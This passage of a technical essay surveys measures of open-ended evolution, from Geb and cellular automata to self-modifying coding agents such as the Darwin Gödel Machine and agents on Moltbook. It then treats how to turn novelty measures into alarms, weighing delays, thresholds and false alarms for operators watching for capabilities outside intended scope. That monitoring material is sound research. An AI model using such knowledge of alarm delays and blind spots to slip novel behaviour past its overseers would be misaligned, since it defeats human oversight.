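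Channon calls this calculation fanciful, and it does extrapolate from three doublings of experimental data across another twenty. Even if the exact figure is wrong, making Geb bigger looks like a hopeless way to evolve anything as complex as a worm.

The experiment also shows that a plateau can be falsely reassuring. Someone who had raised only the neuron limit would have concluded that Geb's growth was bounded. A plateau is evidence only about that run under its particular limits, so an operator should expect to check again after adding memory, agents or computing time.

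### Channon's five-step procedure

In 2024, Channon combined the activity test with the scaling test. The researcher stops at the first failure:

1. Calculate total activity without a shadow, which is cheap. If it is bounded, the system cannot pass.
2. Correct activity for chance with the repeatedly reset shadow.
3. Check that new activity stays positive and that corrected total and median activity are unbounded.
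4. Raise the physical limits repeatedly, and check whether the ceilings on diversity and complexity keep rising.
5. Work out how fast complexity rises with those limits.

Geb is the only artificial system that has passed the third step and the only one that anyone has tested at the fourth. At the fifth step, Channon would most like someone to overcome Geb's logarithmic growth, and suggests that ongoing major transitions or the evolution of evolvability might help.

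The procedure makes claims more precise because Channon wants researchers to state how long a quantity kept rising and how far they raised the limits. Researchers must still judge whether the curves in steps 1 and 3 are bounded. The order of the steps could also be a problem. If total activity levels off only because the world is too small, the system fails at step 1 and never reaches the test that would reveal the reason.

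### Outlasting the recurrence time

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) defines "unbounded" in a way that a finite run can satisfy. An isolated deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. The maximum number of steps this can take, called the recurrence time, equals the number of states. Part of a larger system counts as unbounded if it goes longer without repeating than it could in isolation.

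Adams and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 possible rules. A row of three cells has 2³ = 8 states, so under a fixed rule it must repeat a state within eight steps. They let the rule change during the run, and called a three-cell "organism" unbounded if its states, or its sequence of rules, went more than eight steps without repeating. To count as open-ended, it also had to be innovative, meaning no fixed rule could have produced the same sequence of states.

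The table shows the share of runs that met both conditions.

| What changed the organism's rule | 3 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Its own state and rule, together with an environment of equal size | 0.02% | 1.06% |
| An outside environment alone | 42.47% | 0.7% |
| Random changes | 7.42% | 0.00047% |

Adams and colleagues found no successes among eight-cell organisms when the environment alone or chance changed the rule. Organisms whose own state influenced their rule succeeded more often as the environment grew. With seven cells and an environment two and a half times as wide as the organism, 5.34% succeeded. The researchers conclude that this kind of feedback is the only one of the three mechanisms that keeps working in larger systems. The evidence is thin, since the organisms with feedback had at most seven cells and their success rate in equal-sized environments fluctuated between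 0.02% and 3.41%.

A system can be "unbounded" in this sense and still eventually repeat. A three-cell organism, its rule and a three-cell environment have 8 × 256 × 8 = 16,384 possible combined states, so the whole system must repeat within that many steps.

The definition is also impractical for larger systems. A row of 100 cells has a recurrence time of about 10³⁰ steps, so nobody could observe it for that long. Adams and colleagues suggest instead measuring innovation by how often the rule changes, because more innovative runs tended to have longer recurrence times. Knowing only that a run is innovative is not very informative, since over 99% of runs were innovative when either the environment alone or chance changed the rule.

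This work matters to operators because a population that seems certain to start repeating itself may not do so if users, other programs or fresh data keep changing the rules it follows. A forecast based on the population alone would miss this outside influence.

### A proof that some growth is unpredictable

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Francisco Hernández-Quiroz and Hector Zenil consider systems that never repeat. They treat a system as adapted at a given moment if a short program can work out the environment from the system's state. They conclude that if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps growing without dropping significantly, no algorithm can predict all the moments at which the system is adapted, and any algorithm can find only a finite number of them.

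The proof starts by assuming that an algorithm can list the moments of adaptation in order. The algorithm, the system's rules and the number one million would then be enough to describe the state at the millionth moment. For later states, only the number would need to change. Most large numbers are random strings of digits, which make a description longer without adding structure. The structured part would stay the same size, so complexity would keep returning to a low level, which strong open-ended evolution does not allow.

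This argument requires a complexity measure that gives random strings a low score. The proof covers sophistication, a variant of it, and a variant of logical depth. Its authors conjecture that it extends to any adequate measure of complexity. The proof also assumes that the system is deterministic and has infinitely many possible states, whereas every real computer has finitely many. The one example they give, based on a model by Gregory Chaitin, could not run on any computer because it would have to solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

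The result therefore has little direct bearing on a real run, because an operator doesn't need to predict every future adaptation, and the proof allows an algorithm to find any finite number of them. It does give a reason to distrust claims of a general method for predicting what an open-ended system will do for all time. Forecasting a trend doesn't require predicting individual mutations, and the power law predicted the bacteria's average fitness fairly well without doing so.

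### The Omega measure

López-Díaz and colleagues proposed a measure called Ω (omega) for networks of switches, known as random Boolean networks. Each switch turns on or off depending on the states of several others. Under fixed rules, such a network eventually settles into a repeating cycle, but changing the rules or adding chance can move it to another. For a run of T steps,

Ω(T) = (d₁k₁ + d₂k₂ + … + dₘkₘ) / T²,

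where kⱼ is the length of cycle j and dⱼ is how long the network stays in it.

Suppose a network wanders for 100 steps and then spends 900 steps in a cycle of ten states. Its score is 900 × 10 / 1,000² = 0.009. After 10,000 steps in total, the score has fallen to about 0.001, and it keeps falling towards zero. The score for pure noise also tends towards zero, because the network never stays in any pattern. López-Díaz and colleagues want a high score to mean that a network keeps reaching new patterns and staying in them for a while.

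The formula doesn't guarantee this. If the network spent those 900 steps in nine different ten-state cycles, for 100 steps each, the sum would be 9 × 100 × 10 = 9,000 and the score would again be 0.009. A network that keeps finding new cycles gets the same Ω as one that stays in a single cycle of the same length. A high score may simply mean that the cycles are long.

This makes their experimental results hard to interpret. They simulated networks of 100 switches for a million steps each, with 1,000 networks at every level of connectivity. When all the switches updated together and had few connections, Ω was highest in networks that occasionally changed from one complete set of rules to another. Networks whose individual rules changed constantly at random scored poorly. The high Ω could come from a series of new cycles, as López-Díaz and colleagues believe, or from longer cycles.

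Ω must approach zero in any finite network if the run is long enough, so it describes only the period observed. Scores are comparable only between runs of equal length, and a falling score is not evidence that a run is about to settle down. Ω also has the same emergence problem as activity statistics, because the researcher has to choose the switches in advance.

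## Applying the measures to evolution driven by language models

Most of the systems described so far get their variation from random mutation. In a newer kind of evolution, a language model writes the mutations. The model receives a program and proposes a changed version. An automatic test scores the new version, and an archive keeps it as a possible parent for later rounds.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied evolutionary activity statistics or the MODES metrics to evolution driven by a language model. *Evolutionary ecology of words* (2025), which uses a language model to settle contests between named species, lists indices of diversity and adaptability as future work. I have therefore based the translations below mostly on the measures' definitions.

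### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that edit their own code. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues used tests instead of proofs to evaluate changes.

Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, such as its instructions and tools. The model stays fixed while the code evolves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this scaffolding improvement, as opposed to improvement of the model itself.

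A run starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model reads the parent's test logs and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best children get a further 140.
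5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets about 0.047, so the program is almost as likely to pick it.

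After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, compared with 20% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both runs used models that are now old, so the gains matter more here than the final scores.

The archive made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues always modified the latest working agent, the SWE-bench score reached only 23%. Always picking the best agent gave 39.7%, and having the original agent write every modification gave 39%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether scores would keep improving in a longer run.

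### Counting when nothing dies

The archive never deletes a working agent, so persistence is automatic. If agents are the components, diversity equals the size of the archive and the oldest agent always has the highest activity, a problem the patent database also had.

A better counter would record how often something is used as a parent. Whole agents would still make poor components, because the selection rule makes an agent less likely to be picked each time it has a working child. Features of the code, such as a tool for viewing a file by line number, are more suitable because children inherit them. Each time the program picks a parent, the count for every feature in that parent's code would go up by one. This is similar to the original counter for the strategic bugs.

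Suppose the first agent is number 0 and each child takes the number of its round. In six rounds, the program picks agents 0, 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4 as parents. The first four children each add one feature and keep everything they inherited.

| Feature | Added in round | Age after round 6 | Times used in a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| View a file by line | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Summarise the task | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Replace a piece of text | 3 | 4 | 3 |
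| Make several attempts | 4 | 3 | 1 |

By age, the summary feature ranks second, although no later agent carries it. By use, it ranks last.

The MODES persistence filter needs the same repair. Every archived agent keeps its lineage alive just by staying in the archive, so the filter should require a descendant born within a recent window. The problem is smaller in *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a research agent that keeps a full history but limits the population from which it chooses parents. Lineages can die out of that active population, so the original filter would still exclude some of them.

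Measuring MODES complexity would be expensive because a researcher would have to disable each feature of an agent in turn and repeat the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, so testing 20 features would cost $7,000. The results would also be noisy. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error on 60 tasks is about 6.5 percentage points, so a feature that adds two points would usually go unnoticed. Polyglot is much cheaper, at about $5 per 60 tasks with a smaller model, but the noise would be similar.

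*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) includes a record of features that shows how such counting might work. Its agents modified themselves for ten generations in two parallel lineages, and each could read records of the other's previous attempt. In one experiment, the record lists 14 changes over the first seven generations, but both lineages made the same seven changes in different orders. Counting each feature only when it first appears in either lineage gives 2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0 new features per generation.

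The six changes in the last three generations are harder to count, because all of them seem to concern how agents read and search the records of earlier attempts. They could be six new features, or refinements of a record-reading tool that first appeared in generation 6. Novelty continued to the end under the first reading, but stopped after generation 6 under the second.

### A shadow with random parents

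For an archive, the natural neutral shadow is a second run that picks parents at random but still requires children to be able to edit code. Only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run met this requirement, so without it the shadow would accumulate agents that cannot reproduce.

Like the shadow for Echo, a cheap version would contain only labels and would need no calls to a language model. A full version would have the model write and test real modifications. That could cost about as much as the original run, which took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

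Both versions would have very little data. A typical run of Geb had more than 580 million births, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's run had 80. Channon's repeated resets also require enough time between resets for components to be lost by chance, which cannot happen in an archive that removes nothing. The use counters would help, but a difference of a few selections between the real run and the shadow could easily be due to chance.

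A deeper difficulty is that mutations made by a language model are not blind to fitness. In SelfSearch, the agents received no benchmark tasks or scores during the search, and the search did not favor better agents as parents, but average success after ten generations still rose in all six combinations of model and benchmark. One agent improved from 43.8% to 55.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, though its sister lineage reached only 44.9%.

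A run with random parents may also improve, because the language model proposes useful changes. Subtracting that improvement from the main run's leaves only what the choice of parents contributed. This difference is useful for studying selection, but an operator who wants to know what the agents can now do needs the uncorrected results.

### Drift that runs out of ideas

A model's mutations also drift differently from random ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran the closest thing so far to a neutral shadow. They gave a language model a small program for steering an agent around a grid and had it mutate the program, then mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program. They counted both exact programs and "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

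The table compares random mutation with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite under three instructions. The numbers are averages per chain.

| Source of mutations | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of part of the program | about 270 | 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
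| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The first instruction was unusual. Across 50 wordings and three starting programs, 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Most chains found little new after 50 to 100 steps, and many ended up alternating between a few programs.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, so these rankings are uncertain. They tested two models with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it, which suggests that stalling may be less common with the stronger models now available.

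When language models drive evolution, drift may add almost no new variants, whereas earlier sections treated it as adding them steadily. Instructions that look alike to a person can also give very different baselines, so a shadow is useful only if it uses the same model and instructions as the real run. The language in these experiments was very small, and Gurkan and colleagues did not run the programs, so similar programs may have behaved differently.

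### Program text and behaviour give different answers

The choice of component can reverse the result. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs share one memory and try to crash each other. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and mutated the programs, and the goal of each round was to find a new champion that could beat earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues ran the search 96 times, each time starting against a different human-written program.

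They described a champion's behaviour by its results against 317 human-written programs that it had not met during evolution. They described its text by an embedding of the source code, the kind of representation that ASAL uses for pictures. Over the rounds:

- champions beat or tied with a growing share of the human-written programs;
- behaviour changed less and less from one round to the next;
- the 96 runs became more alike in behaviour;
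- the variation in code embeddings between runs stayed about the same.

Novelty appears to slow down when measured by behaviour, but the text shows no sign of convergence. The setup itself causes part of the slowdown within each run, because each new opponent makes less difference as the list of past champions grows. That doesn't explain why separate runs became more alike. The convergence was weak, though, and the fitted curve implies that behaviour would take an exponential number of rounds to settle completely.

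The text result compares different runs at the same round, so it does not measure whether any one run kept producing new code. Kumar and colleagues also apparently embedded the raw source, which would include comments written by the model. Such comments can vary a lot without affecting a battle.

In the same study, programs evolved only against the latest champion often formed circles like rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Evolving programs against up to ten past champions reduced the number of circles by 77%. In MODES terms, such circling could produce change without novelty.

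The same disagreement could arise in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Nearly every child has new program text, so a count of distinct texts would rise almost automatically. If behaviour means the list of benchmark tasks an agent solves, novelty must end once agents have solved them all, and a new tool that doesn't help an agent solve another task does not count as novel. A count of features would fall in between, but a person or a model has to decide where one feature ends and another begins.

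### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, questioned whether a high-scoring agent is a good parent. Their system scores an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants:

clade score = tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children each pass 4 of 10. Its clade score is 20/40, or 0.5. Agent B passes 8 of 20, but its children pass 7 and 9 of 10, so its clade score is 24/40, or 0.6. The Darwin Gödel Machine would rate A higher, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to expand B.

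To test the idea, Wang and colleagues calculated the highest average score that any of an agent's descendants reached, then checked how well different measures predicted it. They left the most directly related test results out of the clade score, which would otherwise have included part of the result it was meant to predict.

| Predictor | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
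| Measure used by the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, the clade score still did better, but its lead on SWE-bench was much smaller (0.51 against 0.41).

The new system also found better agents. With 800 test attempts on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, it raised the score from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% from the same starting point. In a longer run with 8,000 attempts on 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. These scores show continued improvement, but Wang and colleagues did not count new features or behaviours, so the results do not establish continued novelty.

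The clade score does capture evolvability, one of the Tokyo categories that MODES leaves out. Like the measure that Pichler borrowed from Miconi, it measures success by later generations. Its weakness as a forecast is that it needs descendants. A new agent has only its own test results, and the correlations suggest that these poorly predict what its lineage will achieve.

### Why searches stall

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, carried out more than 200 experiments of 1,000 steps each to study how such searches fail. Their tasks included recovering an equation from data and writing fast code for graphics processors. They identified three problems:

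- Failed attempts fill the history that the model reads, and it goes on suggesting similar ideas.
- The model keeps refining what it already has and neglects the rest of the search space.
- Parallel populations exchange solutions on a fixed schedule, whether or not this helps.

On the equation task, runs that did not find a good solution early seldom found one later. Results also depended heavily on luck. In ten runs of OpenEvolve, an existing system, the best final error was more than 1,000 times smaller than the worst, so a researcher who measured only one run would have learned little about the system.

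Yan and colleagues also built a detector for stalling. If s is the best error so far and r is the target, the relative progress of a step is the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

R_t = (s_(t−1) − s_t) / (s_(t−1) − r).

With a target of zero, an improvement from 0.10 to 0.08 counts as 0.2, and so does one from 0.010 to 0.008. The system keeps a running average,

m_t = β × m_(t−1) + (1 − β) × R_t,

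where β sets how slowly the average forgets the past. When m_t falls below a threshold, the search returns to an earlier state or borrows from another population.

This is the only measure in this section that already triggers an automatic response during a run, but it detects stalled progress, whereas an operator fears runaway novelty. It also requires a numerical target, so it would register no progress in a population that kept finding new ways to reach the same score.

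Ahmed and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which a strategy that brings quick early gains often narrows the search and later stalls it. Their agent can examine how concentrated its lineages have become and rewrite its own rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In such systems, the rules of evolution change during the run. A shadow would have to copy each change, and measurements taken before and after a change might not be comparable.

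### Drift on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, while human owners configure and steer them. It has no archive of programs and no test scores, so the components would have to be words, topics or habits that spread between agents.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) measured how far the meaning of each agent's posts shifted. The shifts were generally modest and had no common direction, and the agents that posted most shifted least. A position paper by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) cites behavioural drift on Moltbook as an early sign of the risks of open-ended AI. The socialization study found some drift, but it did not find a population moving together towards anything new.

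A larger study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), compared 13.5 million posts and comments written by 181,585 agents over nearly five months with 10 million from Reddit. It describes a "semantic collapse", or loss of variety in meaning, though some agents remained both varied and distinctive. Interviews and surveys suggest that owners of the more varied agents valued novelty more, gave their agents material that could lead in several directions, and stepped in when the output became repetitive.

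The researchers chose those agents because they were novel, so the study cannot establish that the owners caused the novelty. If the owners did, a novelty measure on Moltbook would partly measure people. A sudden rise might mean only that some owners had changed their instructions.

Words are easy to count as components, but a word can persist while its use changes. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) followed words on Moltbook from week to week. Among words whose use was stabilising, the average drift in meaning ranged from 0.73 for "moltspay" to 1.82 for "voku" on the study's normalised scale. An activity counter would count each word as the same component throughout. The groups contained only three to six words each, so the figures are illustrative.

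The study also lists the words closest in meaning to each one. For "agentscore", which was falling out of use, all five neighbours changed from one week to the next, with names such as "agentvouch" and "trstlyr" replacing "reputation" and "trustscore". Several of the new names still seem to be about trust, so the word may have kept much the same meaning while the services around it changed, even though the new list suggests a complete change of meaning.

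## Turning a measure into an alarm: delay, thresholds and false alarms

To use any of these measures as a warning, an operator needs a rule for when to act on a reading. The rule has four parts:

- a baseline, which is the range of readings a run gives when nothing unusual is happening;
- a threshold, which is how far a reading must rise above the baseline to set off the alarm;
- a delay between the appearance of something new and the alarm;
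- an error rate, or rather two, since an alarm can miss a real event or go off without one.

Changing one part usually affects the others. A lower threshold shortens the delay, for example, but causes more false alarms.

### Delays built into the measures

The MODES persistence filter delays every reading by the length of the filter. For a population of 1,000, the length that Dolson and colleagues found adequate is 1,000 generations. The interval between readings adds to this delay. If readings are also 1,000 generations apart, a component that appears just after one reading is not sampled until almost 1,000 generations later, and it takes another 1,000 to pass the filter. Taking a reading every 100 generations cuts the longest delay from about 2,000 generations to 1,100.

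A shorter filter gives an earlier warning but lets in more noise. Standard population genetics predicts how many lineages would pass by luck alone in a well-mixed population of 1,000 with no selection:

| Filter length (generations) | Lineages that pass by luck, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 160 |
| 100 | about 20 |
| 1,000 | about 2 |

Cutting the filter from 1,000 generations to 100 would therefore give the warning 900 generations earlier, but it would let through about 20 lineages that survived by chance, instead of 2. Both counts should be lower in practice, because selection removes lineages faster than chance alone and many of the chance survivors would carry nothing that MODES counts as new.

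In Geb, the threshold of 30 means a delay of at least 30 snapshots, or 30,000 time steps. At the birth rate of Geb's first runs, nearly three million births would occur in that time, enough to replace the whole population more than 7,000 times.

Some components take much longer because a component gains activity only when the shadow loses it. Channon points out that useful growth rules often have many copies in a genome, so they can survive long periods of random selection. If the shadow lost such a rule in only one in ten intervals, the rule would need about 300,000 time steps to reach the threshold. The components most firmly established in the genome may therefore be the slowest to set off the alarm.

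A threshold of 10 would reduce the minimum delay to 10,000 time steps, but a useless component could reach about that level by chance. Channon also had the lowest values from all 20 runs when choosing a threshold of 30, whereas an operator has to choose one before the run or early in it.

### Adding up small changes

An alarm that considers one reading at a time can miss a small but lasting rise. Change-point methods look for the moment when a series of readings starts to behave differently. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, which comes from industrial quality control. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed the baseline:

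S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k).

Here x_t is the latest reading, μ is the baseline average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose a run normally produces two new components per checkpoint, and the operator sets k to 1 and h to 5.

| Checkpoint | New components | Running total |
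|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |

The alarm goes off at checkpoint 7, three checkpoints after the rise began. An alarm triggered only by a single reading above 5 would have missed the rise.

After the rise, the total grows by about 1.5 per checkpoint, so doubling h to 10 would delay the alarm from about four checkpoints of higher readings to about seven, but it would make false alarms much rarer. If the readings are independent and the baseline is steady, the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to h.

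Evolving systems rarely have a steady baseline. In the tests by Dolson and colleagues, novelty declined over time in Avida and at every mutation rate they tried on NK landscapes. A baseline set early in such a run would later be too high, making the alarm less sensitive. If the operator kept recalculating the baseline from recent readings, a slow rise in novelty would raise the baseline too and might never set off the alarm. A baseline from earlier runs of the same system avoids both problems if the new run behaves like the old ones.

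The cumulative sum also responds only to changes in the rate of novelty. If a run keeps producing two new components per checkpoint, the total stays at zero even when one of them is the first to fall outside the intended scope.

### Early-warning signals for tipping points

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signals that come before abrupt changes. A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance. As it approaches certain tipping points, it recovers more and more slowly, which researchers call critical slowing down. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) lists several signs, including rising variance and rising autocorrelation, which is the degree to which each reading resembles the one before.

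In a simple model, each deviation from the usual state is a fraction a of the previous deviation, plus a random shock. The autocorrelation between successive readings is then a, and the variance is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a², so both rise as a approaches 1.

| a | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance, if the shocks have variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
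| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

These signals are attractive because an operator could calculate them from recent readings of almost any measure without knowing what kind of change to expect.

However, the theory applies to only one kind of tipping, in which conditions gradually change until the usual state is no longer stable. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* also describes noise-induced tipping, in which random shocks can push a system out of a state that is still stable, and rate-induced tipping, which depends on how fast conditions change. A system need not slow down before a random shock tips it.

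The signals can fail even when conditions change gradually. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in three simple systems with several interacting variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) examines pairs of systems in which one can tip the other. In some cases, only the first system showed warning signs.

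Early warning signals have had mixed results on real data. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that they failed to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies. It cites an earlier success, in which a lake flickered between two states before a lasting shift. It also cites a study that found the signals of limited use for lake data, and another on false predictions of abrupt sea ice loss.

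A new capability that starts with one mutation resembles noise-induced tipping, because the mutation is random and the population need not become less stable beforehand. The warning signals seem more promising for gradual changes across a whole population, such as a slow decline towards extinction.

### How *E. coli* evolved to use citrate

The long-term *E. coli* experiment is a good test of whether any measure would have warned of a major innovation, because researchers can revive samples frozen before it happened. The bacteria live on a little glucose, in a medium that contains about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take up when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the citrate to a recipe from around 1950, whose inventor added it to make penicillin kill bacteria more effectively. Later laboratories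 kept the recipe. The researchers knew that the bacteria might evolve to use the citrate, but they made no special effort to test for it.

One of the twelve populations did evolve this ability. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, divide the process into three stages:

1. Earlier mutations prepared the way.
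2. By generation 31,500, a short stretch of DNA had been copied next to itself. This placed a silent gene for taking up citrate under the control of a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.
3. Further mutations improved the ability. Shortly after generation 33,000, citrate users took over and the population grew several-fold.

The ability to grow on citrate was barely useful at first. When Blount and colleagues gave a single copy of the new arrangement to a strain that lacked it, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after running out of glucose to start growing again, but each culture in the experiment lasts only 24 hours. The altered strain still had a competitive advantage of about 1%.

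The evidence for preparatory mutations comes from "replay" experiments, in which researchers revived bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again. Of the 270 clones they used, each descended from a single cell, only 13 produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells of clones from the first 15,000 generations. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve. They knew of no visible effect that would let a laboratory screen for these mutations.

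Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) give a more complicated account in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. They inserted the active citrate gene into bacteria from different points in the population's history and measured its effect on fitness. The table shows the results for strains on or near the line of descent that eventually used citrate.

| Source of the bacteria | Effect on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
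|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The gene was therefore probably slightly helpful at first, then clearly harmful for thousands of generations. Leon and colleagues argue that it could not succeed early on because other available mutations improved growth on glucose much more. By generation 29,000, adaptation to glucose had slowed so much that weak citrate use was among the most beneficial changes left.

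In this population, slower improvement at the old task helped a new ability survive long enough to become useful, so a flattening fitness curve may not be reassuring.

### Whether any measure would have given notice

About 1,500 generations passed between the earliest known citrate user and the takeover. At 6.64 generations a day, that is roughly seven and a half months, so even a fairly slow measure could have given a warning in time.

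A MODES filter with as many generations as the population has cells would have been useless. Each population initially grew to about 500 million cells each day, and 500 million generations would take about 200,000 years. Counting only the five million or so cells that survived each daily transfer would still make the filter about 2,000 years long. The advice to match the filter to the population size comes from tests on populations of 2,000 or fewer, and it does not extend to bacteria.

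A filter of 500 generations, the interval between frozen samples, would have been more practical. It could have counted the first citrate users by generation 32,000, well before the takeover, but only if someone had found them. Their lineage made up no more than about 5% of the population until generation 32,500, and sometimes less than 1%. A researcher would need to sequence about 300 cells to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a lineage at 1%. The novelty count would then have risen by one, just as it would for any other lasting mutation.

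Other measures would probably have missed the ability until it spread:

- Average fitness would have barely changed. Leon and colleagues measured an advantage of 2.2% for the original mutation, which would raise the average by only 0.022% if 1% of cells had it. Their competition tests could hardly detect a difference of 1%.
- The squared measure of spread would have added at most 0.0001 as citrate users rose from nothing to 1%.
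- Compressed genome size would have changed very little, because the new DNA was a copy of 2,933 base pairs in a genome of more than four million.

The preparatory mutations would have been even harder to recognise, because a novelty measure would at best have counted them as ordinary mutations. Early-warning signals also look unpromising, since the fitness effects that Leon and colleagues measured show no steady approach to citrate use.

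The researchers checked each population for cloudiness at every transfer, mainly to detect contamination. On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper found one population markedly cloudier than the rest. Samples grown on plates looked like ordinary *E. coli*, but every earlier alarm of this kind had turned out to be contamination, so the researchers ended the population. They restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000.

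On 10 April, Neerja Hajela reported that the flask was cloudy again, and this time the researchers tested the bacteria for growth on citrate. None of the clones they checked from the 8 April sample could grow on it, while 70% to 97% of those from later samples could, so the takeover had become visible within days. Cloudiness was easy to observe and an effective alarm for this innovation, but it appeared only once citrate users were already taking over, and the researchers dismissed it the first time.

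### When most alarms are false

The first response was understandable, because people have little reason to believe an alarm when all the earlier ones were false. Any alarm for rare events has this problem, even if it is quite accurate.

Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints, and something outside the intended scope appears at five of them. An alarm that catches 90% of these events will catch 4.5 on average. If it also misfires at 5% of the other 995 checkpoints, it will produce about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real.

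| Share of events caught | Misfires at ordinary checkpoints | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 3 | 5 | 38% |

Reducing false alarms greatly raises the share of alarms that are true, while catching every event hardly raises it. But the last row misses two events out of five, so it is not necessarily the best choice. If investigating an alarm takes an hour, 50 false alarms take little more than a week of work, which may be worth it to catch another dangerous capability. The same 50 alarms would be much harder to tolerate if each one stopped an expensive run for a day.

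The figure of five events in 1,000 checkpoints is an assumption, and real events may be rarer. The *E. coli* experiment produced about 1,440 samples in its first 60,000 generations, one from each of the twelve populations every 500 generations. If the first appearance of citrate use is the only event that counts, an alarm with a 5% misfire rate would have gone off falsely about 72 times, with only one real event to detect.

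Watching more measures can increase false alarms. If an operator watches ten independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and reacts to any of them, there will be a false alarm at 40% of ordinary checkpoints. Requiring two measures to agree reduces false alarms. With two independent alarms like the one in the first row, about four of the five events would set off both, and there would be only two or three false alarms.

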